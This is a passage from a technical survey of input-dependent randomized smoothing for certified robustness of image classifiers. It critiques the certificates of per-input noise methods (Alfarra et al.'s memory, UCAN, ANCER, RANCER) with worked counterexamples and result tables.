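Suppose the inputs are points on a line, and the base classifier answers B between 0.95 and 1.05 and A everywhere else. At x = 0 with σ = 1, a noisy copy lands in the B interval with probability Φ(1.05) − Φ(0.95), or about 0.024. The smoothed answer is A, with p_A of about 0.976 and a plug-in radius of about 1.97. At x = 1 with σ = 0.02, the interval extends 2.5 standard deviations to either side, so nearly 99% of the noisy copies give B. A system that uses these two noise levels therefore answers A at 0 and B at 1. The certificate at 0 is false because x = 1 is well inside its radius of 1.97.

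The theorem's radius of 1.97 is correct for a classifier that uses σ = 1 everywhere. With σ = 1 at both points, A also wins at x = 1, with 96% of the votes. The theorem does not guarantee this radius for the system, which is a different classifier because it chooses σ separately for each input.

Gradient ascent pushes the two noise levels apart. At x = 1, the answer is B whenever σ is below about 0.074, and B's radius grows as σ shrinks within that range. A search that starts below 0.074 therefore reduces σ and keeps the answer B. Alfarra and colleagues' code clips the estimated probabilities to between 0.02 and 0.98, which stops the decrease at about σ = 0.0215. At x = 0, the radius for A always grows with σ, so the search keeps raising σ.

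The certificate becomes false only if the search runs for enough steps. Because of the clipping, each step at x = 0 adds only about 0.0002 to σ, even if the search follows the exact slope. Starting from σ₀ = 0.05, 900 steps bring σ to about 0.23, and the radius certified with 100,000 samples falls just short of the B interval. After about 1,600 steps, σ is near 0.38 and the radius exceeds 1, so the certificate is false. Reaching σ = 1 takes more than 4,500 steps.

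A search over the whole range would avoid this error. At x = 1, A has a radius of 1.75 with σ = 1, while B never has more than 0.05, so the search would choose the large σ at both points. In high dimensions, however, even a perfect search can fail. For an input with 3,072 dimensions, nearly all noisy copies lie at a distance of about 22 from the input when σ = 0.4 and about 55 when σ = 1. The base classifier can give unrelated answers at these two distances.

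For example, suppose f returns B everywhere within a distance of 25 from x. Beyond that distance, f returns A on x's side of a flat boundary that passes 2 units from x, and B on the other side. At x, the best radius for B is about 1.6, with σ just over 0.4, and the best radius for A is about 1.97, with σ near 1, so the search chooses A. At a point 1.9 units closer to the boundary, the radius for A is less than 0.1, while the radius for B can still reach about 1.6, so the search switches to a small σ and returns B. The plug-in radius of 1.97 at x covers this point, so it is false. The two noise levels here differ by a factor of less than 3. Súkeník and colleagues derived a general limit on such differences, which tightens as the dimension grows.

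### How the three searches justify their certificates

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that the usual procedure does not certify their classifier, because the classifier chooses a new σ for every input, including inputs inside the certified region. To fix this, they store earlier inputs and certificates in a memory that overrides conflicting answers. The memory never changed anything in their experiments, so the results in the table are the plug-in radii.

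Chen and colleagues instead defend a weaker guarantee, which they call asymmetric robustness. If g(x, σ) is the smoothed answer at x under noise level σ, their theorem guarantees that g(x + δ, σ(x)) equals g(x, σ(x)) for every δ within the radius. They explicitly do not claim that g(x + δ, σ(x + δ)) equals g(x, σ(x)), although these are the answers the system would give at x + δ and x. They consider neither form of robustness better, since each describes the stability of some smoothed function.

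That reply doesn't address the attack. In the one-dimensional example, the certificate at 0 is true for noise frozen at σ = 1, and the certificate at 1, with a radius of about 0.045, is true for noise frozen at σ = 0.02. An attacker who moves the input from 0 to 1 still changes the answer. Chen and colleagues withdrew the paper in September 2021, saying they planned to rewrite the entire text and the proofs. Their notice does not mention the soundness of the certificate.

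In a short passage on deployment, Kung and Chen accept that a deployed system may need a consistent σ. They suggest either adding the memory used by Alfarra and colleagues or using a constant σ. They tested the constant σ on tasks with two answers, such as "cat" and "not cat", setting one noise level per task based on the best values for that class. This raised ACR from 0.250 to 0.337 for cats and from 0.317 to 0.457 for birds. They also propose giving each owner of a phone with face recognition a personal σ, set before the phone is used.

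Both proposals are sound because σ no longer depends on the image the system receives. But this also means the noise is no longer input-dependent, so the proposals don't support the results in the table. A classifier with ten classes could not use a separate σ for each class in this way, because it would need to know the class before choosing the noise.

### Noise generated by a neural network

UCAN, the method of Hong and colleagues, replaces the search with two small convolutional networks and gives every pixel its own noise. They call this certification-wise noise. The first network takes the image x and produces an offset μᵢ(x) for each pixel. The second takes x + μ(x) and produces a multiplier σᵢ(x) for each pixel. The base classifier then receives x + μ(x) plus Gaussian noise of strength σᵢ(x) in each pixel. A scaled hyperbolic tangent at the output of each network bounds the offsets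 and multipliers, which cannot exceed 1 in absolute value with the published setting.

Both networks train together with the classifier, using much the same objective as UCAN uses for dataset-wise noise. Generating the noise takes little time, because the networks run only once per image. Certifying an ImageNet photograph took 27.4 seconds, compared with 27.1 for isotropic noise.

Hong and colleagues compared certification-wise noise with published results for up to 15 earlier methods, using the same sampling settings as for the fixed patterns. They tested on all MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images and on 500 ImageNet images. The table uses the ordinary ℓ2 radius. The best earlier result can come from a different method at each radius.

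| Dataset | Radius | UCAN | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 85% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 77% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.25 | 65% | 23% |
| MNIST | 2.25 | 97% | 40% |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | 53% | 58% |
| ImageNet | 3.5 | 38% | 19% |

The headline gain of 182.6% is the relative increase in certified accuracy from 23% to 65% on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy at 2.25 was lower, at 57%, when measured by proxy radius. A region's proxy radius is never smaller than its ordinary radius, so the two figures must come from separately trained models. Hong and colleagues also report gains for other norms. For ℓ∞, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 6/255 was 73%, compared with 38% for the better of two earlier methods.

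The CIFAR-10 result is remarkable given how much noise it requires. No multiplier can exceed 1, so a radius of 2.25 means at least 98.8% of the noisy copies agree. Because of the sampling cap, every pixel must also have a multiplier of at least 0.59. With fixed isotropic noise at σ = 1, Cohen and colleagues' networks had a plain accuracy of only 47%. Better noise placement may explain part of the difference, but the offsets suggest another explanation.

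The offset network receives the image before the noise is added and is trained to help the classifier give the right answer. It can therefore learn to recognize the class and add a pattern that identifies it, so that the classifier only has to detect the pattern. Offsets of size 1 are large enough for this, because ten random patterns of +1 and −1 over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image remain easy to tell apart under noise with a standard deviation of 1, even after a perturbation of norm 2.25. Hong and colleagues report that the network produces large offsets to compensate for strong noise, but they don't measure how much information about the class these offsets carry.

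### What frozen noise guarantees

Hong and colleagues argue that UCAN's certificate is sound without a memory. They say that in earlier input-dependent methods, the noise depends on both the clean input and the perturbation, so x and x + δ receive different noise. In UCAN, the noise parameters depend only on the clean input and stay the same for every perturbation considered during certification. According to them, the certified region describes robustness conceptually and does not require adding noise to the perturbed inputs. They add that randomized smoothing always depends on the clean input, since p_A comes from noisy copies of it.

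Their Theorem 7 guarantees that if the class c_A wins at x under the noise with parameters μ(x) and σ(x), it also wins at x + δ under that same noise, provided δ lies within the certified region for that noise. The printed proof omits a shift of the input that the proof of their general theorem includes, but the omission is easy to repair. Once μ(x) and σ(x) are held fixed, the noise is ordinary anisotropic noise, and the change of units proves the result.

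The theorem is therefore true, but it describes a classifier that UCAN does not use for prediction. The prediction algorithm first generates μ and σ from its input. Under attack, that input is x + δ, so the noise has parameters μ(x + δ) and σ(x + δ). This is the same mismatch that Hong and colleagues criticize in earlier work. The search of Alfarra and colleagues also computes σ from the input alone, and σ differs at x + δ only because the search runs again there.

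The use of the clean input in ordinary smoothing does not support the argument either. With fixed noise, p_A measured at x describes a smoothed classifier that the system also uses at x + δ. Certification-wise noise defines a separate smoothed classifier for each clean input, so the system switches to another one when the input changes.

A frozen certificate may guarantee very little, as the marking pattern shows. Let h be an ordinary, easily fooled image classifier. Suppose the offset network adds the pattern for the class h predicts, the multipliers are all close to 1, and the base classifier classifies by the pattern. With the offset frozen, almost no perturbation of moderate size changes the prediction, so every image gets a radius of about 3.8. Certified accuracy at radius 2.25 therefore equals h's accuracy on unperturbed images. But any attack that fools h also fools the deployed system,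 because the offset network adds the pattern for the wrong class.

Certifying the received image doesn't help either. Suppose an attacker has changed the clean image x into x′, and h now gives the wrong class. Freezing the noise computed from x′ gives a certificate with a radius of about 3.8 around x′, and x lies within that radius. The certificate correctly guarantees that x would get the same wrong label under the noise from x′. But the system would have used different noise on x and classified it correctly.

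This construction does not prove that the trained UCAN networks behave this way. A direct test would attack the full system and let it generate new noise for each perturbed image. If an attack succeeded within an image's certified radius, the certificate would be false for the deployed system. Training without offsets would also show how much of the gain depends on them, although the multipliers could still carry information about the class.

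Frozen noise gives a true guarantee if the attacker cannot influence the noise parameters and the system uses the same parameters for the perturbed input. Both conditions hold when the noise is chosen beforehand, as with UCAN's fixed patterns or a phone owner's personal σ. They can also hold when the defender has the clean input. For example, a camera might compute σ from the original photograph and send it over a protected channel, while an attacker can alter only the photograph on its way to the classifier. The certificate then holds if the receiver uses the camera's σ instead of computing a new one.

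This second case has limited practical use. A single σ is easy to protect, but UCAN's offsets and multipliers together contain twice as many numbers as the photograph. A defender who can protect all of them could instead protect the photograph itself, or classify it at the camera and send only the label.

In most uses of image classifiers, the defender never has the clean input. A filter for uploaded images receives whatever the user sends, and a car's camera photographs a road sign after someone has put stickers on it. In these settings, the system computes its noise from an input the attacker has already changed, so the frozen-noise radius does not bound the perturbation needed to change its answer.

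## Data-dependent smoothing with a memory of past certificates

The plug-in radius at x fails because the system may use different noise at x + δ and so give a different answer there. Alfarra and colleagues fix this by making later answers agree with earlier certificates. Their system records every input it has certified, with its label and certified ball. If a new answer would contradict the record, the system changes the new answer, not the old certificate. Each certificate therefore holds for all later answers as long as the system keeps the record.

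### How the memory settles conflicts

The memory starts empty. For each new input, the system searches for σ, takes the votes and computes the plug-in radius, just as it would without a memory. It then compares the new ball with every stored ball. Two balls overlap if the distance between their centres is less than the sum of their radii, and there are three cases:

- If the overlapping balls have the same label, there is no conflict. The system stores the new input with its label and radius unchanged.
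- If the labels differ and the new input lies inside the stored ball, the new input takes the stored label. Its certified region becomes the largest part of its own ball that fits inside the stored one.
- If the labels differ and the new input lies outside the stored ball, it keeps its own label. The system shrinks its radius until the two balls no longer overlap.

These rules prevent stored balls with different labels from overlapping. If an attacker perturbs a stored input by less than its certified radius, the perturbed input stays inside that input's ball and gets the same label.

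The labels and radii depend on the order in which inputs arrive. In the one-dimensional counterexample to the plug-in radius, point 0 has label A with a radius of 1.97, and point 1 has label B with a radius of 0.045. If 0 arrives first, its ball covers 1, so the system relabels 1 as A. If 1 arrives first, it keeps the label B. Point 0 then lies outside the stored ball around 1, but its own ball overlaps that one, so the system shrinks the radius of 0's ball to 1 − 0.045 = 0.955.

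Each order gives a consistent set of certificates, but for a different classifier. If A and B are the correct labels, the order that starts with 0 has the higher ACR (0.985, compared with 0.5 for the order that starts with 1), even though it misclassifies point 1 and the other order classifies both points correctly.

The published rule and the printed code treat a relabelled input slightly differently. Under the rule, point 1 keeps its small radius of 0.045 because its ball fits inside the stored one. The code instead uses 0.97, the distance from point 1 to the edge of the stored ball. Both radii are sound, since every point up to that edge gets the stored label.

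### Storing noise levels instead of labels

Wang and colleagues proposed a related method in 2021. Súkeník and colleagues describe it as splitting the input space into robust regions and using one noise level throughout each. Every certified ball must lie within one region, so x and x + δ receive the same σ and the standard proof applies. According to Sun and colleagues, the regions are ℓ2 balls that the system creates and stores as test inputs arrive.

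In the one-dimensional example, suppose 0 arrives first and the system creates a region around it that has σ = 1 and extends past 1. When 1 arrives, the system must use σ = 1 for it too, and A wins. The memory of Alfarra and colleagues gives the same answer, but here the answer comes from a new vote at 1.

This agreement is expected, because at the stored noise level every point in the certified ball would get the stored label, except where sampling error made the radius too large. In effect, the memory makes the noise level constant within each stored ball. Sun and colleagues are therefore justified in grouping the two methods together, even though Alfarra and colleagues' system still computes a new σ for every input.

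After ordinary pretraining, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the network using noise with a roughly optimal σ for each training image. Their method could outperform the best existing ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10, mainly on CIFAR-10. Súkeník and colleagues object that both training and prediction appear to need a lot of computation, and that the classifier depends on the order of the inputs.

### Measured gains

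Alfarra and colleagues tested their system with base classifiers trained in three ways. The first is plain training with Gaussian noise. The second is SmoothAdv, the adversarial training method of Salman and colleagues, which trains on images perturbed to mislead the smoothed classifier. The third, MACER, adds a term to the training objective that rewards a larger certified radius. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at radius 0.5, taking the best result over several training noise levels. In the last column, each training image also had its own σ.

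| Training method | Dataset | Fixed noise | Per-input noise at certification | Per-input noise in training too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | CIFAR-10 | 40.1 | 47.8 | 50.4 |
| Gaussian noise | ImageNet | 49.0 | 53.6 | 58.4 |
| SmoothAdv | CIFAR-10 | 46.7 | 52.1 | 52.8 |
| SmoothAdv | ImageNet | 54.6 | 57.4 | 58.8 |
| MACER | CIFAR-10 | 43.6 | 52.3 | 52.7 |

The CIFAR-10 networks with plain Gaussian training used a fixed σ for the first 50 passes through the data. In each of the remaining 150 passes, the method took one gradient step on the σ of every image, starting from its value in the previous pass. Alfarra and colleagues fine-tuned existing ImageNet networks in this way for 30 passes. The fixed-noise baseline used the same networks without the extra training, so that training may account for part of the gain from 53.6% to 58.4%.

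Choosing σ at certification produced most of the improvement in four of the five rows, and training added at most 1.4 points for the stronger training methods. The total gain at this radius over each dataset's best fixed-noise result was 6.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on ImageNet. These differences do not match the gains of 9% and 6% over the strongest baseline given in the abstract.

Per-input training also protects plain accuracy, though the best-of-several figures partly hide this. For CIFAR-10 networks that were trained with Gaussian noise and started from σ = 0.25, using per-input noise only at certification lowered plain accuracy from 74.5% to 68.1% at the settings that gave the best certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Adding per-input training brought plain accuracy back up to 73.8%.

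The method also raised certified accuracy on ImageNet with uniform noise, from 67% to 70% at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5.

The memory did not have to relabel an input or shrink a radius in any of these experiments. Alfarra and colleagues suggest three reasons. Images have so many dimensions that two test images are usually much further apart than the certified radii. If two images are close enough for their balls to overlap, the classifier tends to give them the same label. Finally, σ stays at or below about 1 to preserve accuracy, which limits the radii to about 4σ.

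These explanations are plausible for a test set of separate photographs. But an attacker deliberately chooses an image that is close to the original and that the classifier labels differently. The absence of conflicts among clean test images is therefore weak evidence of how often the memory would have to intervene under attack.

### Storage, search and parallel use

The memory grows with every certified input. At one byte per colour value, a 224 × 224 photograph takes about 150 kilobytes, so a million need about 150 gigabytes. Súkeník and colleagues point to autonomous driving as a case where this would be a heavy burden. A single camera recording 30 frames of this size a second would add about 16 gigabytes an hour.

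Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that storage and search time both grow in proportion to the number of stored inputs, but they say the extra running time is negligible compared with the gain in certified accuracy. Including the search for σ and the use of the memory, certifying an ImageNet photograph took 136 seconds on average, compared with 109.5 seconds for fixed noise. They leave more efficient designs to future work.

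For certification, search time is a minor problem. Comparing a photograph with a million others takes about 150 billion multiplications, roughly as much work as a few dozen runs of the paper's ResNet-50. Certification takes 100,000 runs. An input inside a stored ball needs no votes, because the memory already determines its label.

The computation time matters more for everyday prediction. An ordinary smoothed classifier can classify an input using 100 noisy copies, without computing a certificate. Alfarra and colleagues include full certification in their estimate of prediction time whenever the input lies outside all stored balls, because the memory needs a region for each new entry. For most new photographs, a prediction would therefore take minutes instead of a fraction of a second.

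Sun and colleagues note, in discussing Wang and colleagues' regions, that test-time storage also prevents parallel inference. The problem is milder for a memory of labels, because several processors can search for σ and collect votes at the same time without using the memory. Only the final comparison has to happen in a fixed order.

Separate devices are harder to coordinate. Súkeník and colleagues give the example of mobile phones that all use the same classifier. If the phones don't share a memory, one can certify an image while another gives a different answer to an image inside the certified ball. A fixed-noise certificate, by contrast, holds on every device that runs the same classifier with the same σ.

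### The order of queries as a way to attack

Alfarra and colleagues accept that their classifier depends on the order of the inputs, but say the order made no difference in their experiments because they found no conflicts. This is true of the reported scores. However, Súkeník and colleagues object that an attacker could choose the order, and they argue that a fair comparison would use the worst certified accuracy over all orderings of the test set.

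In the one-dimensional example, an attacker can halve the certified radius at 0 by submitting point 1 first. An attacker can do more damage with an altered image that receives a wrong label and a large certified ball. If the ball contains the original image, anyone who later submits the original gets the wrong label too. Without the memory, the attack would affect only the altered image.

The memory also offers no protection until the system has stored the clean input. Suppose an attacker submits point 1 to a system that has just started. The system returns B, although it would have certified A at 0 with a radius of 1.97 if someone had submitted 0 first. No stored certificate is false, because none exists yet, but the attacker has changed the answer with a perturbation smaller than the radius that a test of the system would report for 0.

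With fixed noise, the certificate at x holds whether or not anyone computes it, so an attacker who submits x + δ gets the same answer before and after the system has seen x. If the system relies on a memory of past certificates, the guarantee at x covers only inputs that arrive after x. Its certified accuracy on a test set therefore measures protection against an attacker who submits an input after the system has seen the clean image.

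That sequence is unusual in practice, because the defender rarely receives the clean image. Loading known images into the memory in advance would protect those images, but a new photograph of the same object would usually be too far from them to benefit.

Restarting the system also removes the protection. In discussing Wang and colleagues' method, Súkeník and colleagues give the example of a camera that recognizes faces at the entrance to a high-security building. The camera would have to keep its stored regions for as long as it is in use, because a restart would let attackers exploit images from the previous session. The same applies to a memory of labels.

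### Sampling errors across many certificates

The failure probability of α = 0.001 applies to each certificate separately. When a system relies on many stored certificates, the union bound says that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. Sun and colleagues use this bound to combine two certificates in their method. For a memory of 1,000 certificates, the bound is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so it guarantees nothing about the memory as a whole.

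The system can easily fix this problem by setting α to 10⁻⁷ for each certificate, which keeps the total failure probability for 10,000 certificates at 0.001. With 100,000 noisy copies, this lowers the sampling cap on the radius from about 3.8σ to about 3.6σ.

An overestimated radius can make a certificate false when the noise is fixed. A system with a memory still gives the stored label everywhere in the oversized ball, so the certificate remains true of later answers. The error instead appears as labels that a vote at the stored noise level would not have supported.

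### Would any radius do?

If the memory can make an overestimated radius true, it can also make an invented one true. Súkeník and colleagues consider this probably the most serious problem with the method. The formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A) comes from a proof about constant noise, and they argue that it loses its meaning once the guarantee depends on the memory. A system could use an accurate classifier with almost no noise and assign every input the same large radius, just small enough to avoid conflicts in the test set.

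Súkeník and colleagues estimate that a radius of 4 or 5 would cause no conflicts among the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. A classifier with 95% plain accuracy would then have 95% certified accuracy at radius 4. By comparison, Alfarra and colleagues' Gaussian-trained networks with per-input noise at certification reached 1.2% at radius 2.0. Súkeník and colleagues give no measured distances to support their estimate, but their argument would hold even with a few conflicts, which would barely lower certified accuracy over 10,000 images.

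Alfarra and colleagues concede that the memory could work with any choice of radius, but they argue that arbitrary choices would score badly. If the radii are too large, many later inputs will fall inside stored balls, and the system will have to change their labels or shrink their regions. If the radii are too small, certified accuracy at large radii will be low. They conclude that a good score requires a classifier that balances accuracy and robustness well.

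Their own results undermine this reply. The penalty for large radii comes entirely from conflicts, and they found none. A radius can therefore be larger than smoothing justifies without causing conflicts between test images. In that range, a larger radius improves the score without any penalty.

The plug-in radius has one advantage over an invented number. If the system stores the plug-in radius, a relabelled input gets the label it would have received at the stored noise level, whereas with an invented radius of 4, the system may impose a label that no vote at any noise level would support. Súkeník and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they call the formula meaningless here, but they are right that benchmark results cannot be used to tell a justified radius from an inflated one.

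They suggest that larger test sets would reveal conflicts, because the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as 1/√N for N samples. That rate holds for two-dimensional data. In k dimensions, the distance shrinks as 1/N^(1/k). If images vary in about 20 independent ways, a test set 100 times larger would bring nearest neighbours only about a fifth closer.

Deliberately perturbed images would be a much better test. An attack could search the ball around a certified image for an input that the system would label differently if its memory were empty. Each success would show that the plug-in radius was false for the system without a memory, and that an attacker who submitted this input before the clean image could change the answer. Certified accuracy could then count only the images for which a strong attack of this kind fails, although a failed attack would not prove that the radius is safe.

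## ANCER: an optimised ellipsoid for each input

A memory can protect certified regions of any shape, so a system can also give each input its own anisotropic noise. ANCER, by Eiras and colleagues, starts from the σ that Alfarra and colleagues' search finds for an input, then lets the noise strength vary between dimensions, so the certified region becomes an ellipsoid. It needs a memory for the same reason as the isotropic method.

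### The optimisation problem

Let σ₁, …, σ_d be the standard deviations for input x, and let r be the gap ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) under that noise. The ellipsoid has semi-axes σᵢr, and its proxy radius is r times the geometric mean of the σᵢ. ANCER's goal is to

maximize r · (σ₁σ₂⋯σ_d)^(1/d), subject to r · min(σᵢ) ≥ r_iso,

where r_iso is the best radius with isotropic noise. The left side of the constraint is the smallest semi-axis, so any solution contains the best isotropic ball.

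This constraint is hard to enforce because r depends on the whole network. Eiras and colleagues therefore solve a relaxed problem, which rewards a large inner ball without requiring one. They maximize

r · (σ₁σ₂⋯σ_d)^(1/d) + κ · r · min(σᵢ), subject to σᵢ ≥ σ̄ for every i,

where σ̄ is the isotropic solution and κ sets the weight of the inner ball. The lower bound on σᵢ improved their results, but it doesn't guarantee that the ellipsoid contains the isotropic ball, because r can fall as the noise increases. Suppose a two-dimensional input has σ̄ = 0.5 and r = 2, and raising σ₂ to 1 reduces r to 1.8. The proxy radius rises from 1.0 to 1.27, but the inner ball shrinks from 1.0 to 0.9. The original problem rules this out, while the relaxed one prefers it whenever κ is below about 2.7.

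The search again uses gradient ascent, with 100 iterations and 100 noisy copies in each. It updates the σᵢ with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, and resets any σᵢ that has fallen below σ̄. Including the isotropic search, certification takes 2.7 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 147 seconds for an ImageNet image, compared with 1.8 and 136 seconds for the isotropic method alone.

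### Overlapping ellipsoids

Testing whether two regions overlap is harder for ellipsoids than for balls. ANCER first encloses each ellipsoid in a ball whose radius is the ellipsoid's longest semi-axis. If the balls don't overlap, neither do the ellipsoids. Otherwise, ANCER runs an exact test.

Let the ellipsoids have centres a and b and semi-axes αᵢ and βᵢ. A point z lies in both if Σᵢ(zᵢ − aᵢ)²/αᵢ² and Σᵢ(zᵢ − bᵢ)²/βᵢ² are both at most 1. Any weighted average of the two sums, with weights t and 1 − t, is then also at most 1. Subtracting the smallest value this average can take from 1 gives

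K(t) = 1 − Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / (αᵢ²/t + βᵢ²/(1 − t)).

The ellipsoids are disjoint exactly when K(t) is negative for some t between 0 and 1. Because K is convex, a one-dimensional search finds its minimum, and each evaluation needs only one term per input dimension. For example, suppose two ellipses each have semi-axes 0.5 and 2, and their centres are 1.2 apart along the short axis. Their enclosing balls overlap, but the ellipses are disjoint because K(½) is −0.44.

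If a new input lies outside a stored region with a different label but its own region overlaps it, the system has to shrink the new region. Finding the largest ellipsoid that avoids the stored one is difficult, so ANCER uses a ball. It finds the point of the stored ellipsoid nearest to the new input, which requires solving one equation in one unknown. The new radius is just under the distance to that point, or the smallest semi-axis of the new ellipsoid if that is shorter. (The printed formula uses the smallest diagonal entry of the ellipsoid's matrix here, which is a different quantity and could give a ball that is too large.)

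If the new input lies inside a stored region with a different label, ANCER abstains. Alfarra and colleagues' system instead returns the stored label and fits a smaller ball inside the stored one. Eiras and colleagues drop this step because it is hard to find the largest ellipsoid inside another. Abstaining weakens the guarantee. An attacker who stays within a certified region still can't obtain a different class, but may be able to force an abstention. The change seems unnecessary, because the system could return the stored label without computing a new region.

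The published results use a stricter rule, under which the classifier abstains whenever two regions overlap. Eiras and colleagues call these results "worst-case" and chose the rule to make the comparison with memory-free methods fair. An abstention never counts as correct, so a lucky order of inputs can't raise the score by giving an image its neighbour's label when that label happens to be right. Few regions overlapped, and no test image fell inside a stored region with a different label.

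### Results

Eiras and colleagues tested networks trained with Gaussian noise, SmoothAdv and MACER, certifying the full CIFAR-10 test set and 500 ImageNet images. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at four ℓ2 radii. Each accuracy is the best across networks trained at several noise levels, and ACR combines these networks in the same way. For ANCER, every column except the last uses the ball inside the ellipsoid.

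| Training and dataset | Noise | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | ACR | Average proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, CIFAR-10 | fixed | 86 | 51 | 27 | 6 | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| | isotropic per input | 82 | 62 | 39 | 14 | 1.117 | 1.117 |
| | ANCER | 86 | 77 | 53 | 17 | 1.449 | 1.772 |
| MACER, CIFAR-10 | fixed | 87 | 59 | 37 | 14 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| | isotropic per input | 88 | 66 | 40 | 9 | 1.007 | 1.007 |
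| | ANCER | 84 | 67 | 34 | 11 | 1.136 | 1.481 |
| Gaussian, ImageNet | fixed | 70 | 56 | 41 | 19 | 1.098 | 1.098 |
| | isotropic per input | 71 | 59 | 46 | 24 | 1.234 | 1.234 |
| | ANCER | 70 | 70 | 62 | 42 | 1.810 | 1.981 |

For the Gaussian-trained CIFAR-10 networks, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rises by 11 points when each input gets its own σ, and by another 15 points when the noise strength can also differ between dimensions. For SmoothAdv networks, switching from isotropic to anisotropic per-input noise raises certified accuracy from 63% to 73% on CIFAR-10 and from 62% to 66% on ImageNet.

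The exception is MACER, where ANCER certifies fewer images than fixed noise at radii 1.0 and 2.0 but has a higher ACR. Joining the reported points with straight lines gives fixed noise the larger average up to radius 2.5. ANCER's advantage in ACR therefore probably comes from the 9% of images with radii above 2.5, which is the bias towards easy inputs that Sun and colleagues describe.

The relaxed problem often fails to preserve the isotropic ball. On CIFAR-10, Eiras and colleagues found that ANCER's inner ball was at least as large as both isotropic balls for 83% of images with Gaussian training, 73% with SmoothAdv and 50% with MACER. On ImageNet, this held for 94% of images with Gaussian training and 90% with SmoothAdv.

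The ellipsoids are only modestly elongated on average. The average proxy radius is 22% above the ACR of the inner balls in the Gaussian CIFAR-10 results and 9% above it on ImageNet. For some CIFAR-10 images, however, the largest σᵢ is about five times the smallest. The strongest noise generally falls on background pixels.

With uniform noise and the ℓ1 norm, most of the improvement in the inner region came from the isotropic search. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 46% with fixed noise, 58% with isotropic per-input noise and 63% with ANCER. On ImageNet, ANCER raised ACR only from 0.729 to 0.730, although the average proxy radius reached 1.513. The ℓ1 gap p_A − p_B can't exceed 1, so a nearly unanimous vote leaves little room to enlarge the inner region. The search can still lengthen the other axes.

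### Why the inner ball grew

The larger ℓ2 balls are surprising, because ANCER only adds noise to the isotropic solution, and extra noise usually lowers p_A.

The radius of the inner ball is min(σᵢ) times the gap r, so one of these factors must have increased. Eiras and colleagues checked whether ANCER did better only because it ran for 100 more iterations than the isotropic search. They ran the isotropic search for 100 extra iterations on CIFAR-10, using a SmoothAdv network trained at σ = 0.25. The resulting σ values had a similar distribution to ANCER's smallest σᵢ, but ANCER's gaps were much larger. They conclude that the optimized noise fits the decision boundaries better and makes the smoothed classifier more confident.

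The gap is a factor in both terms of the objective, so the search can improve the objective by raising confidence as well as by adding noise. With 3,072 adjustable strengths, it can put the extra noise wherever it helps the leading class. However, the test is a weak check on early stopping because it matches the number of steps but not their size. At Alfarra and colleagues' step size, 100 steps usually move σ by only about 0.02. A full search over σ would have been a better control.

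Higher confidence also doesn't necessarily mean the image is further from a decision boundary, because the search raises confidence in whichever class leads at the input it receives, even if an attacker has altered that input.

The ImageNet results are somewhat suspicious. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 70%, the same as plain accuracy, so almost every photograph that the best network classifies correctly has a certified radius of at least 0.5. But the network misclassifies 30% of photographs, so we would expect some of the correctly classified ones to be very close to a decision boundary.

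The improvement depends on tuning the noise to each image. Eiras and colleagues averaged the optimized covariance matrices for a SmoothAdv network trained at σ = 1.0 and used the average for every CIFAR-10 image. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 21% with the average, 35% with fixed isotropic noise and 41% with ANCER. ACR was 0.329, 0.565 and 0.871, respectively. The average would not need a memory, because the noise is the same for every image. This was a harsh test of fixed patterns, though, because the network had trained only on isotropic noise, whereas Hong and colleagues trained their dataset-wise pattern together with the classifier.

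### RANCER: rotated ellipsoids

RANCER, Rumezhak and colleagues' extension of ANCER, tilts the ellipsoids by writing the covariance matrix as UΣ̂Uᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that give the directions of the ellipsoid's axes, and the diagonal matrix Σ̂ contains the variances along those axes. To sample the noise, RANCER draws a vector with covariance Σ̂ and multiplies it by U.

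Optimizing U directly would take a lot of computation, because it has 3,072 × 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 image. Rumezhak and colleagues instead use the eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at x. Earlier work had linked high curvature of the loss to low robustness. RANCER then optimizes only the noise strengths along these directions, starting from the isotropic σ and keeping each within a set range around it. Using the Hessian's eigenvalues as the strengths, or as their starting values, made the noise too strong. Labarbarie and colleagues optimize the full covariance matrix directly for each input.

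On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, RANCER improved on ANCER at every radius. The table again gives certified accuracy in per cent, based on the inner ball.

| Noise | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | ACR | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 56 | 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 4.2 |
| Isotropic per input | 38 | 15 | 1 | 0.25 | 4.9 |
| ANCER | 75 | 43 | 7 | 0.46 | 7.65 |
| RANCER | 81 | 48 | 11 | 0.53 | 19.1 |

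The average proxy radius also rose, from 0.72 to 0.80. But computing the Hessian takes so much memory that Rumezhak and colleagues could process at most 4 images at a time, compared with 128 for ANCER. The overlap test now involves inverting full matrices instead of adding up one term per dimension. The system also has to store U for every image, which takes about 38 megabytes per image at four bytes per entry, or nearly 380 gigabytes for the CIFAR-10 test set.

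It is unclear how much the Hessian contributes. A standard ResNet-18 is piecewise linear, so near almost any input its ten class scores are linear functions of the pixel values. The usual cross-entropy loss then curves in at most nine directions. The other 3,063 eigenvectors have eigenvalue zero and can be any perpendicular vectors in the remaining space, so the Hessian determines only a small part of U. A comparison with random rotations would show whether those nine directions explain the gain.

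If they do, the noise could be described with far fewer numbers. Hong and colleagues suggest low-rank, block-diagonal or sparse covariance matrices as a compromise between diagonal and full ones. Noise with separate strengths in nine chosen directions and one common strength in all others would need about 28,000 numbers per image, compared with 9.4 million for a full matrix.

### What the numbers can be compared with

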